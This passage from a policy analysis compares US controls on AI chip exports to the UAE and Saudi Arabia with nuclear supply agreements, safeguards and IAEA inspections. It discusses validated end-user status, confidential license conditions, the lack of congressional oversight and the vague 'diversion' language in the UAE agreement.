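Even validated status has never given companies much security. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China at the end of the year. It described the withdrawal as closing a loophole, not as punishing a violation. G42 faces a similar risk of losing its approval, which expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts.

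License conditions are another precedent. BIS has long been able to require an exporter to report on goods after delivery or a buyer to keep them at a particular site. Since individual licenses are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often it did so for AI chips. Some duties that look new in the 2025 and 2026 rules may have existed for years in confidential licenses. The same may be true of the strict conditions that G42 and Humain accepted in November 2025.

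Governments have made promises to each other about computing power before. In the 1980s, the United States and India signed a memorandum on protecting sensitive technology, and India later bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting after long negotiations over safeguards. Those safeguards concerned one machine for a public institution, while a similar promise today may cover hundreds of thousands of chips that thousands of customers use over the internet.

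### Nuclear supply assurances

The closest older model for the Gulf agreements is in nuclear trade. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must generally have an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to its country. The foreign government promises not to use them for nuclear explosives, to protect nuclear material, and to get American consent before transferring it to another country. Individual exports still need licenses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, also asks recipient governments for formal assurances under its published guidelines.

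The United States has previously tied a friendly country's access to American technology to its government's promises, including promises that remain in force after delivery. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, for example, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. It then built a nuclear power plant with South Korean reactors. The agreement shows that a Gulf government will accept strict limits on a valuable technology if it gets reliable access in return.

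The UAE's AI agreement has had less oversight than nuclear cooperation agreements receive. Nuclear agreements are public, and the President has to submit them to Congress, which can block them. Neither the United States nor the UAE has published the AI agreement, and Congress did not vote on it. Nuclear agreements also usually give the United States the right to demand its material and equipment back if the other country tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, but the published terms for the UAE include no such right for chips.

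Verification differs even more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants in countries without nuclear weapons. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the amounts with the plant's records, and use seals and cameras between visits. No international agency inspects data centers. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but they could not tell by examining a chip whether it had trained a model for a military customer or recommended films. They would need the operator's records, and even those might not reveal what the customer was doing.

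Chips have one advantage in that they age quickly. An H100 loses much of its strategic value within a decade as better chips replace it, whereas plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years. A government might therefore accept intrusive inspections of its AI chips for a few years, even if it would refuse permanent ones.

A vague promise also caused a dispute in nuclear trade. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. In response, supplier governments asked for assurances that excluded nuclear explosives of any kind. The UAE's published promise to prevent "diversion" could lead to a similar dispute, because it does not specify whether renting chips in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company counts.
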